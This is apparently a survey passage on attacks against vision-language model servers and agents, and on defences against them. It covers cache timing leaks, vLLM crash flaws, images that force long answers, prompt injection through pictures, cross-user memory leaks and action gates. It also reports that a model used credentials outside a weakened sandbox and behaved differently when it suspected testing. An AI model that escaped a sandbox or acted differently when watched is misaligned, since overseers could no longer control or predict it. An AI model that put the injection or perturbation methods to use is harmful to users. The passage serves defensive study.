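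CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry. Suppose Alice sends a standard form followed by her account number, and the attacker sends the same form with a guess at the number. The system detects that a second user is reusing the form and flags the last entry the two requests share. From then on, only Alice can reuse her entries beyond that point. The server recomputes the rest for everyone else, so the attacker's next guess takes the same time whether it is right or wrong.

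In effect, the attacker gets one guess, or none if an honest user has already sent the same form. The system also can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, because there is no earlier entry to flag. In tests on four collections of prompts, it protected about 96% of the prompts containing personal information. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that only full isolation protects all of them.

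The system doesn't read the prompts, so it also blocks some harmless reuse, but its average performance stayed within 5–10% of an unprotected cache. It can switch itself off when the server is too busy for the time differences to be visible. This saves more work, but the administrator has to choose the cut-off well. In one test, attacks stopped succeeding only when the cut-off was above about 60%.

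*Mirage* (November 2026), a defence unrelated to the advertising attack of the same name, keeps even sensitive prompts in the shared cache. It disguises response times only when it detects a pattern of requests that looks like probing.

### Inputs that crash the server

Other flaws let a single request stop the service for everyone on the server. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes one in the code for Idefics3, a type of vision model. vLLM misread the dimensions of a specially made image and crashed, which shut down the server completely, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773*.

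According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026), vLLM put no limit on the number of frames in one type of video request, so a single request could use up the server's memory.

Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* describes a crash that an attacker can cause without sending an image. The attacker sends text containing the markers that normally stand for an image or video, but attaches neither. One request was enough, and some installations ran at reduced capacity until someone restarted them by hand. The Nixpkgs security tracker lists the affected versions.

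| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22773 | Misread image dimensions | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-34755 | No limit on video frames | 0.7.0 to before 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-44222 | Markers without an image or video | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) describes a crash caused by wrongly shaped embeddings, which are image features that a client computes in advance and sends in place of the picture. Like the first two flaws in the table, it scores 6.5. All three score higher than the hashing flaw because they are easy to exploit and take the server down.

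A crash does no lasting damage to users' data, and updating the software removes the cause. A large service that runs many copies of vLLM would lose only one copy at a time, although an attacker could keep sending the same request. The attacker may not need an account if the service fetches images from the web, because an honest user's request could load the harmful image.

The most serious of these flaws, combined with a separate bug in software that decodes images and video, could let an attacker run his own code on the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that when vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed a memory address. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses to make them harder to attack, and the leak cut the number of possible addresses from about four billion to about eight.

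Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because a successful attack compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability. A successful attacker could presumably read other users' requests and change their answers. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. The attack needs both this flaw and the decoder bug, so fixing either one stops it.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes an image loader for one model that would open web addresses and local files named by a user, without the usual safety checks. vLLM's developers had added those checks elsewhere after three earlier advisories but had missed this loader.

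### Images that force very long answers

An image can also tie up a server without exploiting a bug. A model stops writing when it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, perturbed pictures to postpone the end token. The main part of their search minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\text{end}}(\tilde{x})$$

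where $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end token at position $i$ in an answer of $N$ tokens. If a model had a constant 2% chance of stopping after each token, its answers would average 50 tokens. Lowering the chance to 0.2% would raise the average to 500. Two other terms made the wording less predictable and the model's internal states more varied, to keep it from falling back on its usual short answer.

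The perturbed images made answers about eight times as long on average across four older models (BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4). Response time and energy use rose roughly in proportion to length. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that response time on one set of photographs increased by amounts ranging from about twofold for InstructBLIP to 24-fold for BLIP.

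*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 with the same kind of photographs, and answers grew by only 58–84%. But the test allowed changes to just 5% of the picture and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-VL already wrote about 400 tokens for a clean picture, so the cap limited its answers to about two and a half times that length.

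Xing and colleagues' own attack works without the model's weights. It tries small patches, measures the length of each answer and keeps the patches that produce the longest ones. Qwen3-VL's answers became 2.33 times as long and InternVL3's about four times as long, close to the length cap. Much of the extra text was repetition.

They also tested three commercial models. Answers were 82% longer on ChatGPT-5, 42% longer on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38% longer on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and response times roughly doubled. These results are less certain. Claude's response time rose 2.29-fold, far more than its answer length, so something else, such as changing server load, may have contributed. They also used only 500 queries per service. Finding one effective patch on Qwen3-VL took about 960 queries on average, so they can't have tested many pictures.

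Stopping the model when it repeats itself shortened the attacked answers by only 27–36%. Penalizing repeated words shortened them by 45–66%, but it also changed 94 of Qwen3-VL's 100 answers to clean pictures.

An attacker can rely on other people to submit the images. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes images meant to be posted publicly and picked up by honest users, so the images must work with many questions and produce plausible answers. *VidDoS* (Tang et al., 2026) extends long-output attacks to video with a single patch that works across different videos.

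### Do other users have to wait longer?

None of these results shows that other users wait longer. Xing and colleagues measured one request at a time on a dedicated processor, and Gao and colleagues measured the response time of the attacked request itself. No one appears to have published a measurement of how a long-output image affects other users' waiting time.

The closest evidence comes from text attacks. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), half to three-quarters of the requests to a vLLM server were designed to produce endless answers. Honest users waited only about 3–6% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

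The reason is a technique called continuous batching. If an older system works on 16 requests at once, it might wait for all 16 answers to finish before starting new ones, so one endless answer would hold up everybody. vLLM starts a new request as soon as any answer finishes, so the endless one occupies only one of the 16 places.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-output attacks mostly slow down the attacker's own requests, but their main experiments show that this is true only while the server has memory to spare. In those experiments, the same attack filled the shared memory for keys and values with long answers, so the server had to interrupt some requests and keep others waiting. The average wait on Qwen3-8B rose from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and one request in a hundred waited 58 seconds or more.

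An attack designed to fill this memory was far more harmful. It raised the average wait to between 11 and 36 seconds on Qwen3-8B and to about 100 seconds on Gemma 3, and each run cost the attacker less than a dollar. These tests used one processor and vLLM's default settings, which don't limit how much memory each customer can use. Running the model on eight processors largely neutralised the attack. Wang and colleagues also recommend memory quotas for each customer, strict limits on answer length and fairer queues.

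Images might fill the memory faster than text because they take up more of it from the start. They can also cause delays without an attacker. Papaioannou and Doudali found that text requests usually got their first token within a tenth of a second, while video requests took 1–10 seconds. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, a short question may have to wait behind a video. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of real workloads, also warns that requests with many images can block others while the server encodes them.

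Papaioannou and Doudali's solution lets light requests overtake heavy ones and gradually raises the priority of any request that has waited a long time. It cut the average wait for the first token by up to 9.3 times compared with systems that reserve separate processors for images. But it estimates how heavy a request is from the work needed before the answer begins, so it would treat a picture designed to produce an endless answer like any other picture. The server would still need a limit on answer length.

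## Defences across the cases and how they fare when attackers adapt

A limit on answer length protects a shared server, but it doesn't help someone whose agent obeys instructions in a stranger's picture. Other defences apply to several kinds of attack. They alter the image, change the model, screen its inputs, or restrict what the surrounding software will do. Many look strong in tests because the attacker made the image before the defence was in place, so results against attackers who adapt to the defence are more informative.

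### Compressing, resizing and purifying images

JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 10, JPEG stores a strength of 43 as 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 disappears, because JPEG still stores 40. But one that raises it to 46 makes JPEG store 50, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10.

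An attacker who expects compression can look for changes that cross these rounding thresholds. Rounding provides no useful gradient, so he computes the model's answer with real JPEG compression and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. If the defence resizes or compresses images by a random amount, he can average over many versions:

$$\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(\hat{y} \mid t,\, g_i(\tilde{x})\big)$$

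Here each $g_i$ is one way the service might process the image. The search favours a picture that works after most of them.

Accounting for image processing during the search helped the screenshot patches survive resizing, the shopping attack survive compression, and the infectious picture survive both. Image processing is therefore a low-effort way to stop careless attackers and make the others work harder. The main drawback for ordinary users is lost detail, such as the small print on an invoice.

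Purification is a more thorough version of the same idea. A generative model adds random noise to the picture and then reconstructs a clean version, which tends to replace the perturbation with ordinary detail. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes more of the real detail, which the model has to invent. An attacker with a copy of the purifier can include it in the search for a perturbation, though this takes more computation.

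Even perfect purification would not remove large, readable instructions or the false details in Vis-Poison's edited photographs, because both look like normal parts of a picture.

### Vision encoders trained on perturbed images

Developers can also train the encoder to resist perturbations. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the training procedure attacks the network at every step and then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. A version for CLIP called FARE, which Schlarmann, Hein and others published in 2024, solves

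$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the new one and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over training pictures. For each picture, the inner search finds the perturbation that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean picture. Training then reduces that distance. The new encoder's features stay close to the ones the language model already knows, so a developer can replace the encoder without retraining the rest of the VLM.

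This defence could help in several of the cases, including manipulated photographs in chats, patches on web pages and perturbed pages in document stores. Because it faces an adaptive attack throughout training, its results are more credible than those of a filter tested on old images.

But the protection is partial, and it weakens when the perturbation exceeds the budget used in training. The published FARE encoders were trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, whereas Visual Memory Injection used 8/255 and the screenshot patches 25/255. Training with a larger budget may make an encoder miss faint lines and fine print, because it learns to ignore small changes in pixels. A robust encoder will probably also still read instructions written in an image, because it is meant to read text.

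### Training models to treat text in images as data

A model could learn to read the text in an image without obeying it. One way is to train it on images that contain instructions and reward answers that deal only with the user's request.

Current models may already do this to some extent. Chen and colleagues suggest that VLMs get less practice in following instructions from images than from text, and so tend to treat words in a picture as part of the document. A single unrefined injection rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but produced the tool call in 78% of cases on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The commercial models were much less resistant when an attacker could keep refining the injection, although successful attacks on Claude took a median of 17 rounds.

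Their attack specifies how the answer should begin. It is hard to train against because the model can comply and still do the user's task.

Users also sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a picture. A model that ignored all of them would be little help to someone who photographs a recipe and asks for help cooking it. The model has to work out which instructions the user wants followed, and an attacker can write instructions that look like those.

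### Simple defences tested on three commercial models

Chen and colleagues tested seven lightweight defences against the images they had refined for the tool-call attack. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use a tool only if the user's current message asks for it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
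| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add extracted text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add all extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. The prompt about tools included the attack's usual opening words as an example of what to ignore, but it made almost no difference on GPT-5.5. Blurring the image worked far better on that model than on the other two.

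The three defences at the bottom of the table use GPT-5-mini to extract the text from the image. Removing the injections from this text helped less than one might expect, probably because the VLM still received the original image, which contained the injection. The best average result came from supplying all the extracted text, including the injection, with notices before and after the text saying it was untrusted. This suggests that the warnings helped more than the filtering. Giving the VLM only the filtered text would remove the injected image, but the model would also lose charts, signatures and layout.

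These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because Chen and colleagues didn't adapt their images to any of them. An attacker could repeat the same search with the defence switched on. Larger letters, for example, might partly overcome blurring. On the undefended Claude model, success rose from 7% with 8-pixel text to 32% with 20-pixel text. But larger letters are easier for a person to notice, so blurring would still have some value.

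The tests don't measure how much the defences disrupt ordinary use either. A prompt that forbids tool use unless the user requests it in the current message could interfere with an agent halfway through a long job, because the user gave the instructions many messages ago.

### Detectors that read less than the model does

A separate detector can examine each input and block anything that looks like an injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a common gap in this approach. A company filters text messages for dangerous requests, so an attacker sends a harmless message with an image that contains the request in writing. The VLM reads both, but the filter checks only the message.

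Adding text recognition helps, but the detector can still miss attacks. It may check the full-size image when the instructions become legible only after the service shrinks it, as in the Trail of Bits attack. Checking the exact pixels that the VLM will receive fixes this. Text recognition may also miss faint letters that a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can read, and it can't detect picture puzzles or perturbations.

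A VLM detector can read more of what the main model reads, but then the same image may fool both. Bhattarai and Vu make this point about any learned filter that processes the attacker's content. Chen and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive text injections succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues adapted pop-ups to each defence, and these usually succeeded too.

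False alarms are the main drawback for users. Suppose one image in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless images. Out of a million images, it would catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A company might accept that rate if an alarm only stops the agent from using tools for that message, but not if each alarm blocks the user's request.

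### What developers' own tests show

Developers' published results suggest the models themselves are becoming harder to hijack. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful prompt injections against browser agents in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8.

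The result for browser agents is impressive, but it doesn't establish a zero success rate for attacks through shared images. The Decoder's example of an injection is hidden text on a web page, which is unlike a perturbed picture. Chen and colleagues also allowed about a hundred times as many queries per image as the Gray Swan test allowed attempts.

Attack success can depend heavily on the number of attempts and the type of agent. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. The actual rate was lower even after 200, so some attacks or scenarios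 must be much harder than others. The success rate for one number of attempts therefore can't be reliably converted into a rate for another.

Different tests can also rank the same model differently. Mythos 5 had a record Gray Swan result, but Anthropic reports that it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. An analysis published by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the system card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

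None of these figures can be assumed to hold for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 may also be less likely to follow instructions in a picture when it suspects a test than during ordinary work. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

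### Keeping one user's memory away from another

Software can also limit the harm an image does, however the model interprets it, for example by keeping one user's content from reaching another user.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with synthetic users whose agents shared a memory. The memory sometimes returned one user's entries to another. Three measures each blocked this leak: dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of each search result. Server caches can also be separated by labelling entries by customer, as *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes.

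In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store to test what happens when users' logins are not kept separate. In their main set-up, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps an agent needed. Changing the search method or the wording of the notes produced figures from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the store by user removed the problem.

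The agents rarely used the wrong login when they had several notes to choose from. In a harsher test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. They split the chance of harm into three parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{change} \mid \text{use})$$

Exposure means that another person's login reaches the model, use means that the agent acts with it, and change means that the other person's account is altered. In this test, exposure was certain. DeepSeek's model used the wrong login in 31 of 35 runs and altered the account in 10 of those, so the chance of harm was 10 in 35, or about 29%. Dividing the store would reduce the chance of exposure to zero.

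Naming the owner in each note reduces the second factor. Across several models, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. When its memory was correct, each model completed slightly fewer tasks (three to five) with the names than without them. The names offer little protection against someone who can falsify them, because misuse largely returned when a note named the wrong owner. The name therefore has to come from an authenticated login, not from text the agent has read.

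Separation also fails if part of the software doesn't enforce it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that one service checked only the customer's organisation when an agent requested a memory by its ID, so agents could read memories meant for other agents in the same organisation. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system in which a summarising step extracted facts from Alice's private notes and saved them without recording her as the owner, which exposed them to others. The developers found the error before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner to the new entry.

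Routing every request through a single checkpoint makes such omissions less likely. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), agents never received each other's private memories in 450 trials, but the trials didn't include a hostile agent that tried to impersonate another.

Strict separation prevents agents from learning from other users' experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that sharing experience improved results, but agents sometimes applied other people's preferences to the current user. A reasonable compromise is to share general lessons, such as how a website works, and keep preferences and logins private. Attackers could still target the shared lessons. Access rules can also be too strict or leak information. *GateMem* (2026) found systems that refused authorised users, and others that withheld a protected record but confirmed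 its contents in their replies.

### Recording sources and protecting standing instructions

An owner label doesn't show whether an entry is trustworthy. If Alice's agent saves an instruction from a picture on a website, the entry belongs to Alice and passes every ownership check. The system also needs to record that the content came from a stranger's picture.

Summaries have to preserve this record. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents saved a user's tentative claim as something more certain. A stranger's instruction could similarly come to look like an established rule. One remedy is to give a summary no more authority than its sources had, unless someone with the right authority endorses it.

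Good records also help with cleanup. In one study that Lin and colleagues discuss, deleting harmful skills an agent had learned recovered little of its lost performance, because later skills built on them remained. Deleting those too recovered more. But thorough deletion can remove a lot of useful material. In a test of the LinEra system, deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73% of derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, compared with 3.8% when each covered four turns. With shorter summaries, removing a poisoned picture and everything derived from it therefore erases less useful material.

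For an agent in a group channel, the most valuable rule is that only its owner can change its standing instructions. The software has to enforce this rule through file permissions. OpenClaw's written warnings didn't prevent the simulated Discord attack, but a sandbox that protected the permanent files stopped AgentWorm.

An attacker can't get past a file permission by rewording the image. They would need a software flaw, access to the owner's account, or a way to get the owner to approve the change. They could also wait until the owner asks the agent to remember something, then use an image already in the conversation to alter what the agent saves. Showing the owner the exact text before saving it would guard against this. This would be a minor inconvenience, since most people don't change their agent's standing instructions every day.

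The rule should also cover ordinary shared files. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which some agents with their memory switched off passed goals to later agents through files.

### Checking actions without showing the checker the image

An agent also has to act on things other than its own files. Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate between the model and its tools. The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in the details. An ordinary program then allows or blocks the action based on facts such as who made the request and where the data came from. Separate software carries out the approved actions.

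Suppose an image in a group channel leads the model to propose forwarding the owner's private emails. The gate refuses because an unverified member made the request and the data is confidential. It never processes the image, so no perturbation or wording in the image can directly influence the decision. Bhattarai and Vu prove that a forbidden action can't go through if the gate is correct and every action passes through it. The proof covers the design, so a company still has to build the gate properly and write good rules.

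Fixed rules work well for actions that are never allowed, but many actions are acceptable only if the user wants them. A second language model could compare each proposed action with the user's request. It should see the request and the action, but not the image or the first model's reasoning, which may repeat the attacker's arguments. The attacker might still hide text in the action's details, such as an email's body or a file's name, so the checker should receive those details as clearly marked data, or receive only the ones it needs.

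When a request is vague, any checker has little to compare the agent's actions against. If the user asks an agent to buy a good kettle, a perturbed product picture can change which kettle the agent buys, and the purchase still matches the request. A price limit would cap the loss but wouldn't prevent the manipulation.

The gate can also track information and withhold private details from a model that handles messages from strangers. That would have prevented the leaks in Chen and colleagues' test, but the assistant could not then answer questions that need those details, even for authorised users, unless it handled those questions in a separate conversation.

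### Fixed limits or more robust models?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, because the model distinguishes them by their content, which an attacker can shape. They compare the problem to early web security, where developers stopped some injection attacks on databases by sending commands and data separately, rather than by getting better at spotting suspicious text.

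The argument about guarantees is convincing, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail. Their theorem proves only that some input has a nonzero chance of fooling the model, which would be true even if attackers needed a billion attempts. The practical case for fixed limits depends on measured results such as those of Chen and colleagues, whose refined images often got past even strong commercial models.

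The two approaches also cover different attacks.

| Attack | Fixed limits | A more robust model |
|---|---|---|
| False advice in a private chat | No effect, because the attack needs no action | Can prevent it |
| Harmful commands to a computer-use agent | Block those the rules forbid | Makes them rarer |
| A product picture that steers a purchase | Cap the loss | Can prevent it |
| Changed instructions in a group channel | Block the change | Makes it rarer |
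| A convincing forgery in a document store | Restrict who can add it | Little effect |
| A picture forwarded between agents | Can block automatic forwarding | Reduces the harm but may not stop the spread |

Fixed limits also help when there is no attacker. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 was tested in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. A sound sandbox would have blocked this behaviour, whatever prompted it.

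More robust models have the advantage of leaving the user's work mostly undisturbed. A strict rule against acting on untrusted content would make a browsing agent nearly useless, because the agent has to act on what it finds on web pages. Looser rules mean more requests for approval, and people who receive dozens a day are likely to stop reading them.

Fixed limits therefore make sense for the few actions that can do serious or lasting harm, such as changing standing instructions, sending private data to strangers and running downloaded code. An agent rarely needs to do these things because of a stranger's picture, so blocking them rarely interferes with its work. For everyday choices, such as which link to open or which product to recommend, rules would constantly get in the way, so users depend mainly on the model to resist the attack.
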